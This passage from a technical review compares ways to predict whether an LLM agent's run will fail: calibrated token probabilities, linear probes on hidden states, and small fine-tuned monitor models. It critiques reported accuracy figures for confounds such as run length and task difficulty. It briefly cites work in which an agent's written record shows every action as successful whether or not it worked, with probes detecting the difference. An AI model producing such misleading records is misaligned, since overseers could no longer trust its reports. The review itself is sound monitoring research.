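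The baseline again had a low ECE without separating successes from failures. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the shell tasks, its ECE was 0.006 but its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing.

### Which features mattered

The most useful features differed between benchmarks. On SimpleQA, Zhang and colleagues found that the L1 regression spread its weight over changes between steps, stability within steps, and the first and last steps. They suggest that an agent answering these questions can fail while searching, while combining what it found, or in its conclusion. On GPQA, where the reasoning is longer, the first and last steps mattered most, especially the last.

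No single feature was important on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fitted the regression five times on each of the eight benchmarks. Variation in step length and the concentration of confidence in the last step each had the largest weight in five of the 40 fits. Features that measure change across steps were selected most often, but this family also has the most features to select from.

The weights are weaker evidence about causes than the paper suggests. When two features carry the same information, the regression can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions. For example, average "attention spread" and average "token volatility" have the same formula, but the paper ranks them separately. They appear among the five most important features 10 and 7 times, respectively, for a total of 17. The top-ranked feature, average entropy, appears 15 times, and it partly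 measures length.

Leaving out whole families of features gives a better test. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, using all 48 features gave an AUROC of 0.843. The ten stability features alone gave 0.828, and the five structure features, which contain no probabilities, gave 0.783. Much of the structure features' performance may come from telling benchmarks apart, since the success rate is far lower on HLE than on SimpleQA and the runs probably differ in length too.

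Length can also be a strong signal within a single benchmark. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) compares mean token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next token, with a regression that uses only step depth and token count:

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |
| Step depth and token count | 0.769 | 0.849 | 0.858 |
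| Token entropy after removing the effect of length | 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.810 |

The values are AUROCs. TextWorld is a set of text adventures, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The two length features outperformed token entropy in all three environments. Token entropy still added information beyond length in ALFWorld and WebShop, but little in TextWorld. If a recalibrator beats last-step confidence, much of its advantage may therefore come from length, so developers should compare it with a predictor that uses only length features.

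Further training of the acting model can also change how its token probabilities relate to success. In TextWorld, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.667 to 0.399 after the model was trained to report its confidence. Lower entropy was associated with success before this training and with failure afterwards. A recalibrator fitted to the old model would tend to assign higher confidence to the new model's failures than to its successes, so the developer needs to refit it after such training.

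### Predicting before the run ends

HTC's published results are for complete runs, and several of its features need the final step. A developer can compute the same features on a prefix of a run, but must then train the regression on prefixes too. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, designed their predictor for prefixes. They wanted to stop runs that were likely to fail on a laptop, so the predictor had to use very little energy.

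For each step, the method records the ten smallest token probabilities, the number of tokens, and how much of the text repeats the previous step. Heavy repetition can mean the agent is stuck in a loop. The method then trains a separate gradient-boosted decision tree model for each step at which a prediction may be needed. Each model is a series of small trees, in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

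The smallest token probabilities show uncertainty that an average hides. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.98 and one has 0.05, the mean is still 0.97, even though that one token might be the name of the file the agent decided to edit. The two or three smallest probabilities at each step were generally the most important features. Recording more of them made little difference. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several documents, the AUROC varied by at most 0.05 as the number recorded went from 1 to 20.

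The predictions were only moderately good. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUROC was 0.6–0.7 in the first four or five steps on FRAMES and SimpleQA. A related coding model gave similar values in the first ten steps on SWE-bench Verified. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the predictor did no better than chance, because the smallest probabilities were much the same in successful and failed runs. Token probabilities therefore may not help predict failure with every acting model, and a small pilot set of labelled runs is an easy way to check.

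### Using the shape of the reasoning text

Without token probabilities, a recalibrator can still use how the agent's text changes over a run. In *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin score each chunk of reasoning on a scale from abstract (such as a general plan) to detailed (such as the exact value of a variable), which they call Semantic Level of Detail. The scores form a curve over the run, and gradient-boosted trees predict failure from features of its shape.

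They obtained the scores in three ways: with a linear probe on SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text; by projecting text embeddings onto an axis from abstract to detailed; and by asking a language model to compare pairs of chunks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, by the same authors, develops the pairwise approach. It fits a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each chunk a score θ. For a pair of chunks, the probability that the judge calls chunk i the more abstract one is

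P(i above j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

A difference of 1 between the scores corresponds to a probability of 0.73. The fitting procedure finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons. The method needs no access to the acting model beyond its visible reasoning, but running the judge takes additional compute.

The predictor had an AUROC of 0.89 ± 0.02 for failures of SWE-agent, a software-engineering agent. This is well above the values for token probabilities on coding tasks, but the agents and datasets differ, and some of the score could come from recognising hard tasks. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin also had DeepSeek-V3.2 make five attempts at each of a set of olympiad-level science problems, and used the predictor to discard weak attempts. This raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%, about 40% of the possible gain from always picking a correct attempt when one exists. The method beat a length-only baseline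 at every level of abstention.

The signal failed on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond and on reasoning from Qwen3-30B. *Semantic Level of Detail in LLM Representations*, a project page about the same scale, reports earlier experiments whose results were also much weaker. In 2,000 reasoning traces from Claude Haiku, the rate of jumps between levels of abstraction had almost no correlation with correct answers (0.003). Average position on the scale predicted how well the model attributed its evidence, with an AUROC of 0.615. The signal seems to depend on both the model and the kind of problem.

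Two related methods have so far dealt with single answers. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compares successive windows of a reasoning text with fixed candidate answers, to measure how firmly the text settles on one of them towards the end. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks the model's uncertainty through maths and logic problems. Uncertainty falls over time in both correct and incorrect solutions, but the two curves differ in certain parts, so their shape helps predict whether a solution is correct.

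### When token probabilities are unavailable

HTC requires token probabilities, so it cannot be used through the many commercial interfaces that do not return them. Zhang and colleagues name Anthropic's Claude models as an example. Software for running models locally may not return token probabilities either. Pham and colleagues used model files from Ollama, a popular program of this kind, but had to run them in llama.cpp because Ollama did not return log-probabilities.

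With open weights, a developer can recover token probabilities that weren't saved during the run by feeding the recorded text through the same model once. Mammen and colleagues replayed text this way to obtain hidden states, and the same calculation also produces token probabilities. The replay must reproduce the original prompts and tool outputs exactly, because each token's probability depends on the text before it.

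For a closed model, the simplest substitute is to ask the agent for its confidence and apply Platt scaling to the stated value. On HLE, stated confidence ranked runs almost as well as HTC with all 48 features, with an AUROC of 0.614 against 0.617. On GPQA it did much worse, with 0.593 against 0.704, and Platt scaling cannot close that gap.

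## Training linear probes on hidden states

A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from a hidden state, which in Qwen-2.5-7B is a vector of 3,584 numbers. That vector can also hold information that barely affects the next token, such as whether the task is going well. A probe reads this information directly. Ruan and colleagues built theirs in six steps:

1. Record runs with known outcomes, including the exact tokens that the acting model read and wrote.
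2. Feed those tokens through the same model again, with its weights fixed, and save the hidden state at the last token of each action.
3. Save it at one layer only, chosen by comparing probes at several layers, ideally on separate runs.
4. Standardise each of the vector's dimensions by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
5. For each round (one action and the environment's reply), fit a regularised logistic regression to the runs still in progress.
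6. Divide the tasks into folds, and score each run with a probe trained only on tasks from other folds.

### Replaying the tokens

During the replay, the model reads the logged tokens in order instead of generating new ones, which is called teacher forcing. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so one pass over a finished run recovers the states of every step, apart from rounding differences. If the agent's software shortened or summarised the context during the run, each step needs its own pass over the context the model had at the time.

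The tokens fed to the model to extract hidden states must exactly match those from the original run. Converting saved text back into tokens can split words differently, and some chat templates drop the model's earlier reasoning. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoided both problems by replaying stored token IDs. They also checked how often the loaded model correctly predicted the next logged token, since a badly loaded model would predict poorly.

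Runs above 16,000 tokens were excluded because long runs use a lot of memory. Truncating them instead would have made the visible prefix depend on the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working.

Saving one vector per step keeps storage small. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded coding runs with a median of 36,000 tokens and 52 steps, from models with 40 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state. At two bytes per number, saving every token's hidden state at every layer would take about 5.9 gigabytes for a 36,000-token run, while saving one vector per step at one layer would take about 0.2 megabytes for 52 steps.

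### Which token to use

The hidden state at the end of an action can contain information about the task, all earlier steps and the action itself, but not yet about the environment's reply. A probe can therefore predict failure before the action takes effect.

However, probes that read only a single token can be unreliable. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states from a model's reasoning to predict whether its final response would be harmful. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, probes on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for probes that averaged over tokens and 0.925 for probes that took the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens. The last-token prediction changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

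Part of that gap arose because the training data did not resemble the test data. When the training data were the model's own reasoning and responses, as they would be for an agent, the last-token probes averaged 0.855 and the maximum version 0.960. The remaining gap may be smaller at the end of an action, because actions usually end in the same format and the states there are easier to compare. Both versions are easy to try on a pilot set.

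### Which layer to use

Silva and colleagues trained logistic probes to predict whether the code, as it stood at that moment, would pass the task's tests. They used two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The AUROC was highest in the middle layers:

| Acting model and benchmark | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 0.591 | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.649 |
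| Laguna-XS.2, Pro | 0.587 | 0.692 | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified | 0.648 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Pro | 0.664 | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.832 | 0.777 |

This is probably because early layers have processed little of the context and the last layers specialise in choosing the next token. Layers 11 to 31 differ by at most 0.04 in each row, so a coarse search over layers is enough.

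Ruan and colleagues chose layer 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 for Llama-3.2-3B and layer 28, the deepest they tried, for Qwen3-1.7B. They describe a separate pilot set only for Qwen-2.5-7B. Choosing the best layer on the evaluation runs inflates the AUROC, though probably not by much when neighbouring layers perform similarly.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues train a small nonlinear probe at each of several layers instead of choosing one layer. They combine the probes' outputs with a final layer that learns how much weight to give each. The combination matched or slightly outperformed single-layer probes, but it has more parameters to fit, which could matter with only a few hundred runs.

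### Why the regression needs a penalty

The probe has one weight for each dimension of the hidden state. For Qwen-2.5-7B that makes 3,584 weights and a constant, but Ruan and colleagues had only 800 runs in each experiment. To give run i any desired logit zᵢ, the weights must satisfy

w·xᵢ + b = zᵢ.

With 800 such equations and 3,585 unknowns, a solution almost always exists, whatever the labels are. The probe could fit randomly shuffled outcomes perfectly, so its accuracy on the training runs isn't evidence that it can predict failure. Collecting somewhat more runs than parameters doesn't solve the problem, because it is a classical result that a linear boundary can still separate random labels perfectly about half of the time when there are twice as many runs as parameters (7,170 runs here).

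The usual remedy is an L2 penalty on the weights, often written with a constant C in front of the log loss. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C · Σ (log loss of each run),

so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to the difference between the average hidden state of failed runs and that of successful runs. This direction is much more stable than a boundary drawn around individual runs, because each average covers many of them.

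Standardising matters because the penalty uses the same formula for every weight. To have the same effect as a dimension that varies between −1 and 1, a dimension that varies between −0.01 and 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large, which incurs 10,000 times the penalty. Zheng and colleagues compute the means and standard deviations from the training split only, which keeps information about the test runs out of the probe.

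Ruan and colleagues set C to the common default of 1, which is a light penalty for so many standardised dimensions. A vector's squared length averages 3,584, so tiny weights can change its logit a great deal. If a training run's vector were at right angles to all the others, its recorded outcome would get a fitted probability of about 0.998, even if that outcome was pure chance. Real hidden states overlap, so the overfitting is less extreme, but the outputs are likely to be overconfident on new runs. Ruan and colleagues used them only to rank runs and set thresholds. Anyone who needs probabilities should first apply Platt scaling on held-out runs.

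Nested cross-validation, which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, is a safer way to set the penalty. They split each training fold again by task and chose the penalty on the inner held-out tasks, without using the test fold.

Some researchers also give the rarer class more weight in training. Zheng and colleagues do this when training probes to find the faulty step, because each transcript has only one positive example. The weight multiplies the predicted odds of the rarer class. If every transcript had 29 steps, the weight would be 28, and a step with a true probability of 1/29 would get a prediction of 0.5. The inflated odds don't matter when choosing the highest-scoring step, but a predicted probability of failure needs correcting afterwards.

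### Many vectors, few tasks

Using every step as an example produces far more data, but much of it is redundant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that states from one reasoning chain are strongly correlated, so it assigns whole questions to folds. Silva and colleagues' 22.4 million hidden-state vectors came from only 1,231 tasks.

Fitting a separate probe for each round means that each run contributes at most one example to each probe. It also prevents a probe from scoring well just by recognising the round number, which hidden states probably encode. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a linear function of the hidden state could predict a run's length so far with an R² of up to 0.98. However, later probes have fewer runs to learn from. In Ruan and colleagues' data, more than a third of runs ended within two rounds.

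Retraining probes on shuffled labels checks this pipeline for leaks. When Silva and colleagues did this for every probe, the AUROC fell to about 0.50. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also inserted a feature that encoded the outcome, and the probe reached an AUROC of 1.000. These controls show that the code works, but not which property of a run the probe has learned to detect.

### Predicting failure from the first rounds

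Ruan and colleagues tested their probes in two environments. In TextCraft, the agent must craft an item by following multi-step recipes, and in WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a request. They ran Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, all small by current standards, 800 times in each environment, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

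On TextCraft, the AUROC after one round was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. The signal took longer to appear on WebShop. The AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 by the third, and later exceeded 0.92. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B became informative only after round 2. Because finished runs drop out, a rise between rounds can partly reflect a change in which runs remain.

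For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to five features of the agent's behaviour:

- average log-probability of the tokens in the current action
- the same average over earlier rounds
- number of tokens generated
- length of the prefix
- number of earlier rounds in which the environment's reply contained a word such as "error" or "invalid"

The behavioural predictor was barely better than chance in round 1 and became useful only around rounds 3 and 4. The hidden-state probe did at least as well in round 1 as the behavioural predictor did in any round.

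The comparison puts the behavioural predictor at a disadvantage, though. Two of its five features describe earlier rounds, so they are empty at round 1. None of the five describes the task, whereas the hidden state contains information about the whole task description. A model that reads the text of the task would be a fairer baseline, because it could also identify tasks that look difficult.

Ruan and colleagues used the probe's predictions to stop runs early, and found that adding the five behavioural features to the hidden state saved no more computation in any of the six combinations of model and environment. They conclude that the hidden states already contain whatever the behavioural features show. But five extra inputs among thousands, all under the same penalty, can have only a small influence on the fitted probe. A better test would fit a second regression with only the probe's score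 and the five features as inputs.

A nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 256 units did not clearly improve the savings either. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, savings were 17.2% with the nonlinear probe and 16.7% with the linear probe, and both varied by more than ten percentage points between random splits.

### These scores pool different tasks

All the AUROCs for TextCraft and WebShop are computed over runs pooled across many tasks. With eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks, at most 1% of the pairs of failed and successful runs in the first round come from the same task. For WebShop the limit is 0.5%. The AUROC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks. A probe could do well just by recognising difficult tasks, even if the training and test sets have no tasks in common.

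An AUROC of 0.86 after one action fits this explanation, because the agent has had little time to make a mistake by then. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' early probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.51 when they compared only attempts at the same task by the same model. Those probes covered different models and only coding tasks, so the result does not establish what the TextCraft probe learned.

Even on pooled AUROC, a simple baseline outperformed their probes. With Laguna-XS.2, a baseline using three features (the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best probe by 0.029 to 0.093 after one, three, five and ten turns. The hidden states also predicted which code repository a task came from, with an AUROC of up to 1.00. A probe could therefore learn which repositories' tasks fail more often.

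### Predicting the state of the code

Silva and colleagues' probes predict whether the program is currently correct rather than the run's final outcome. The AUROC of up to 0.83 in the table above is high for such large models on real coding tasks, but the labels make it easier to achieve than it seems. Before its first edit, the agent is working with the original code, which fails the tests by design, so every hidden state from that period is labelled "incorrect". A probe can therefore score well partly by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, and a hidden state's position in the run is by itself a strong clue to that.

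They also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass the tests k steps later. For Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to 0.55 at k = 25 and 0.52 at k = 50. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell from about 0.82 at k = 0 to 0.65 at k = 25 and 0.60 at k = 50.

Silva and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model represents edits it has not yet made. Two simpler explanations could account for part of the result. A median run contains only two edits, so the label often stays the same for many steps. The advantage that remains after 50 steps could also come from task difficulty, which doesn't change during a run. A test on mixed tasks, restricted to steps just before an edit, would show how much of the result reflects foresight.

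### An AUROC of 0.989 on ALFWorld

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much higher figure. It describes linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acting in the household simulation ALFWorld, that predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. Several controls support the result:

- The probes far outperformed a behavioural baseline, random projections of the hidden states and shuffled labels.
- After the removal of all linear information about the step number, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer.
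- On types of task absent from training, it averaged 0.99.
- On two new collections of runs with other random seeds, it was 0.88–0.91, and on a separate set of ALFWorld tasks 0.88–0.90.
- The same method applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 0.97–0.98.

However, the abstract does not define the failure label, which makes the 0.989 hard to interpret. "Three steps in advance" could mean three steps before the end of a failed run. In that case the probe may partly detect that the run has gone on for a long time, because failed runs in ALFWorld often continue until they reach the step limit. Removing the linear effect of the step number would not fully exclude this. For instance, if successful runs rarely last beyond step 20, any sign that a run has passed step 20 indicates failure, and whether it has passed that step is not a linear function of the step number.

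The probe's score dropped to about 0.9 on new collections. It scored higher on new types of task than on new random seeds, although new types should be harder, so something specific to the first collection may have helped. The values around 0.9 are therefore a better guide to performance on new runs, at least for this label. Ruan and colleagues predicted the final outcome with a similar model in the same environment and reached an AUROC of 0.815 on 477 runs.

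Labelling individual steps can produce a misleadingly high AUROC. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe on a robot-control model to pick out the steps just before a failure. Within failed runs, the probe's AUROC was 0.972, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, was only 0.352.

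The two can differ this much when positive steps are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps come just before a failure. An alarm that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 steps goes off 67 times, and only 27% of those flags are correct.

### What probes reveal about individual steps

*Claim Laundering* (2026) describes linear probes that detect whether an agent's last action took effect. In the hardest setting, every action appeared as a success in the written record, whether or not it had worked. The probes still had an AUROC of 0.74–0.79 on new apps, tasks or goals, 0.16–0.24 higher than the model's own score. For phone tasks, ten labelled runs were enough for the probes to beat the model's score. Task difficulty is less likely to explain these results, because the label can change from one step to the next.

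Finding the step that ruined a long piece of reasoning is harder. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. At intervals through each wrong solution, they let the model continue from that point several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. This gave three kinds of failure:

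- *Capability gap*: the model had almost no chance from the beginning.
- *Near miss*: a correct answer remained within reach at every point tested.
- *Fatal step*: the solution was recoverable until one step, and almost never afterwards.

Subhnil and colleagues' "confidence probe" is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all steps so far, so it is not linear. They trained it using the correctness of the final answer as the label for every step. It separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked or revised its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as worthwhile.

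With the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a probability of success of at least 0.5 to 81% of the solutions with a fatal step and to 47% of the near misses. These miss rates are high partly because of the cutoff. Most solutions were correct, so even a well-calibrated probe needs strong evidence before its estimate falls below 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. The cutoff does not explain why the probe missed a larger share of the solutions that were beyond recovery than of the near misses.

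A second probe, trained on the same hidden states to predict how often the continuations succeeded, reversed that order. Its training differed in other ways too, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Either way, a low score from the confidence probe suggests that an answer is wrong but doesn't indicate whether another attempt would help.

No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that used only the solution's length and guessed a step near the end. With the smaller model, even a probe trained on the position of the fatal step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. One difficulty is that a step is fatal only if the solution never becomes recoverable again, which cannot be determined for certain from only the steps so far. The same difficulty should apply to agent trajectories, since an agent can also undo an error many steps later.

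### What a probe requires in practice

A developer who has the acting model's weights can train and evaluate a probe by replaying trajectories through the model, but predicting failure during a run requires a server that returns the hidden states as the model produces them. Ruan and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used open-source server, can export the states of selected layers. The documented method writes them to shared storage and requires the developer to turn off chunked prefill, a feature that processes long prompts in pieces. Ruan and colleagues did not measure the delay or cost this adds.

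Each acting model needs its own probe, because a probe's weights correspond to the dimensions of one layer in one model. Another model may have a different number of dimensions, and even if the number is the same, dimension 500 in one model has no particular relation to dimension 500 in the other. Fine-tuning the acting model can also shift its hidden states, so a probe, like a recalibrator, may need refitting afterwards.

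If the acting model is closed, the developer can pass the transcript through an open model and probe that model's hidden states instead. Zheng and colleagues did this to find faulty steps in recorded runs. Such a probe cannot use information that the acting model represented internally but did not write down.

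## Training a separate language model to read the trajectory

Developers can fine-tune a monitor to predict failure from the text of the run even when hidden states and token probabilities are unavailable. The monitor can also use evidence from the environment that a recalibrator ignores, such as error messages and test results.

### What FailFast reads

FailFast, a monitor for coding agents by Wang and colleagues, takes as input the task description and the agent's last eight steps. Each step includes the agent's reasoning, its command, and the beginning and end of the output. Short tags mark the type of any error, whether the agent tested its own work, and whether the step produced a patch. The latest step that produced a patch stays in the input even when it is more than eight steps old.

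The monitor's input is limited to about 4,096 tokens. If a prefix is too long, the software first shortens the command outputs and then drops older steps. Each prediction therefore takes a roughly constant amount of computation, while the acting model processes an ever longer history. Wang and colleagues estimate that the monitor adds 0.1–0.6% to the agent's own computation.

FailFast is built on Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned with LoRA matrices of rank 16. Three linear outputs, called heads, take the model's hidden state at the last token as input. The "value" head estimates whether the run will succeed, and the other two estimate test progress. FailFast resembles a linear probe on a small model, except that training also changes the hidden states.

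The training data were 3,850 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, and training took less than six hours on two GPUs.

### The loss, term by term

Let s be the logit from the value head, and a and b the logits from the two progress heads. The targets are the outcome y, the share g of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and the share h of pass-to-pass tests that still pass. Training minimises

L = BCE(s, y) + 0.5 · BCE(a, g) + 0 · BCE(b, h) + 0.25 · [−ln σ(s₊ − s₋)].

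BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, another name for the log loss:

BCE(s, y) = −y ln σ(s) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(s)).

The outcome term, BCE(s, y), trains the prediction the developer wants. On its own, it would treat an agent that has fixed three of four failing tests the same as one that never found the right file, because both are labelled 0 if their runs fail.

The fail-to-pass term separates those two cases because their targets are 0.75 and 0. BCE also works with fractional targets and is lowest when σ(a) = g. All the heads read the same hidden state, so learning to recognise progress can also improve the value head's prediction.

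The pass-to-pass term would train the monitor to detect edits that break working code, but its weight is zero because including it did not improve results further.

The ranking term corrects for task difficulty by using the pairs described earlier, each a successful and a failed run of the same task. If the monitor scores both prefixes equally, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. If it scores the prefix from the successful run higher by 2, the penalty falls to 0.13.

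The ranking term does not conflict with the outcome term. Suppose two prefixes have true success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and exactly one of the runs succeeds. The chance that it is the first is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

The logits of 0.8 and 0.5 are 1.39 and 0, and σ(1.39 − 0) is also 0.8. The correct logits therefore minimise both terms. But the ranking term could not replace the outcome term, because it does not determine the overall level of the scores.

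### From scores to an alarm

Platt scaling first turns the value head's logit into a probability. A second logistic regression then takes this probability, the estimated test progress, and the step number as a fraction of the 100-step limit, and outputs the probability of failure at that step.

FailFast raises an alarm after a set number of steps above a threshold, counted either in total or in a row, and it ignores the first 20 steps. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the estimates at five successive later steps are 0.75, 0.60, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.81. A rule that needs three high values in total triggers at the fourth of these steps, while a rule that needs three in a row triggers at the fifth.

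Wang and colleagues searched for the combination of settings that caught the most failed runs within a given limit on false aborts.

### Results on the model it was trained on

The test set consisted of five runs on each of 100 new tasks. Of these 500 runs, 167 failed. The table shows the percentage of failed runs that each method caught at different limits on the share of successful runs it wrongly stopped:

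| Limit on false aborts | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5 | 21.0 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 45.5 | 34.1 | 29.9 |
| 15% | 58.1 | 43.7 | 40.7 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 48.5 | 46.1 |
| 25% | 68.3 | 54.5 | 50.9 |

At the 5% limit, FailFast stopped 67 runs, of which 51 were failures and 16 would have succeeded. AgentStop, Pham and colleagues' predictor based on token probabilities, caught 35 failures, and step count alone caught 33. Most of what AgentStop detected could therefore have come from run length. Wang and colleagues had improved AgentStop's results by adapting it to predict at every step instead of only once.

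At this limit, 17 failed runs triggered only FailFast and one triggered only AgentStop. A paired significance test gives p = 0.00014. This overstates the certainty because the test treats the 500 runs as independent, but they come from only 100 tasks.

They trained the monitor on other tasks, but used its predictions on the test runs to fit the calibration and choose the alarm thresholds. They searched thousands of combinations of settings, and choosing the best one on the test data tends to inflate the result. In a nested check, they chose the settings on some tasks and measured performance on others, and they report nearly identical settings and performance. They tuned the step-count baseline's alarm in the same way, so the bias should affect the gap between the methods less than the absolute values.

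They also trained separate monitors for two other acting models. At the 5% limit, the monitor for Qwen3.5-9B caught 39.8% of failures, compared with 34.7% for step count alone, and the monitor for Gemma4-31B caught 25.9%, compared with 20.8%. Both monitors beat step count by about five points, half the margin for Qwen3.6-27B.

### Input and model size

Wang and colleagues also trained versions with different inputs and a larger model. These are the percentages of failed Qwen3.6-27B runs caught at three limits:

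| Version | 5% limit | 10% limit | 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailFast (task and last eight steps) | 30.5 | 45.5 | 68.3 |
| Without the recent steps | 22.8 | 35.9 | 56.3 |
| Without the task description | 26.3 | 38.3 | 65.3 |
| With an added summary of the whole run | 31.1 | 44.9 | 64.1 |
| Last two steps only | 32.9 | 41.9 | 59.9 |
| Last 16 steps | 37.1 | 48.5 | 65.9 |
| 4B model instead of 0.6B | 25.7 | 41.3 | 58.7 |

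Leaving out the recent steps hurt performance most, so the monitor does use what happens during the run. But the version without them caught three quarters as many failures as the full version at the 5% limit. If that version's final score still included the step number, as the full version's does, much of FailFast's performance may come from task difficulty and run length.

The summary added to the input described the phases of the run and counted loops and backtracking. It made little difference at the tighter limits and reduced detection at the 25% limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a rough summary distracts a model that can read the text directly.

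Small differences in the table mean little. Extending the window from eight to 16 steps raised the result by 6.6 points at the 5% limit but lowered it by 2.4 points at the 25% limit. Wang and colleagues attribute most such differences to noise and kept the shorter window because it needs half as much compute. The 4.2-point loss from leaving out the task description at the 5% limit could also be noise.

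On Qwen3.6-27B, the 4B model did 4 to 11 points worse than the 0.6B model at every limit. On Qwen3.5-9B the two were closer, and the larger model was slightly ahead at the 25% limit. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small model already detects the available signs of failure. Alternatively, 350 tasks may offer too little variety for a larger model to learn more. Either way, these results don't justify using a larger monitor.

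### A monitor with an AUROC of 0.936

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B as another monitor, also using LoRA of rank 16. They used 7,636 steps from runs on GAIA and HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. (Elsewhere they put the number of training examples at about 4,000.) They labelled every step with the run's final outcome and split the data by task, with 158 tasks for training, 19 for validation and 21 for testing.

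On 1,372 held-out examples, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.936. They then fitted a separate temperature for each acting model on the validation data:

| Acting model | AUROC | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.982 | 2.27 | 0.245 | 0.136 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 8.81 | 0.355 | 0.150 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 1.05 | 0.133 | 0.129 |

For GLM-4.7, the temperature of 8.81 reduces a confidence of 0.95 to 0.58, so the monitor's original probabilities must have been far too extreme. After scaling, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was still at least 0.129 for all three models. Platt scaling might have reduced this gap further.

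The calibration figures for GLM-4.7 are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. The monitor's F1 score on held-out tasks was 0.976, which implies at most 5% of its classifications were wrong. An overconfident classifier with so few errors would normally have an ECE of about 0.05, but the reported ECE is 0.355. The F1 score may use a cutoff other than 0.5, or the ECE may come from different data.

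The AUROC rests on only 21 test tasks, and all steps of a run share one label. The monitor could score well by recognising hard tasks. Vasudev and colleagues also checked whether the monitor gave the successful run the lower risk when an agent had solved a task in one attempt and failed it in another. It did so for 7 of 11 tasks with GLM-4.7 but only 2 of 8 with Qwen-3-8B. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but 9 out of 19 is no better than guessing. A monitor with 14 billion parameters did not improve on the overall AUROC.

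### Cheaper predictors based on behaviour

Pham and colleagues argue against using a language model as the monitor when the agent runs on a laptop, because the monitor's energy use could cancel the energy savings. AgentStop's decision trees need less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours per prediction, whereas a failed question-answering run with the larger of their two models used about 300 milliwatt-hours.

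The strength of this argument depends on the acting model. A 0.6B monitor is tiny compared with a 27B model that uses all its parameters for every token. But the larger model that Pham and colleagues tested activates only about 3 billion parameters per token, so the monitor would use about a fifth as much compute per token as the agent. On short runs, a monitor that rereads several thousand tokens at every step could add noticeably to the total compute.

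AgentStop needs token probabilities, but other low-compute predictors use only the log of the run. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaces each message with a label for its type, such as "search", "edit" or "execute", and builds a state machine whose current state is the last label. For SWE-agent, the machine has 25 states and records how often each type of message followed each other type.

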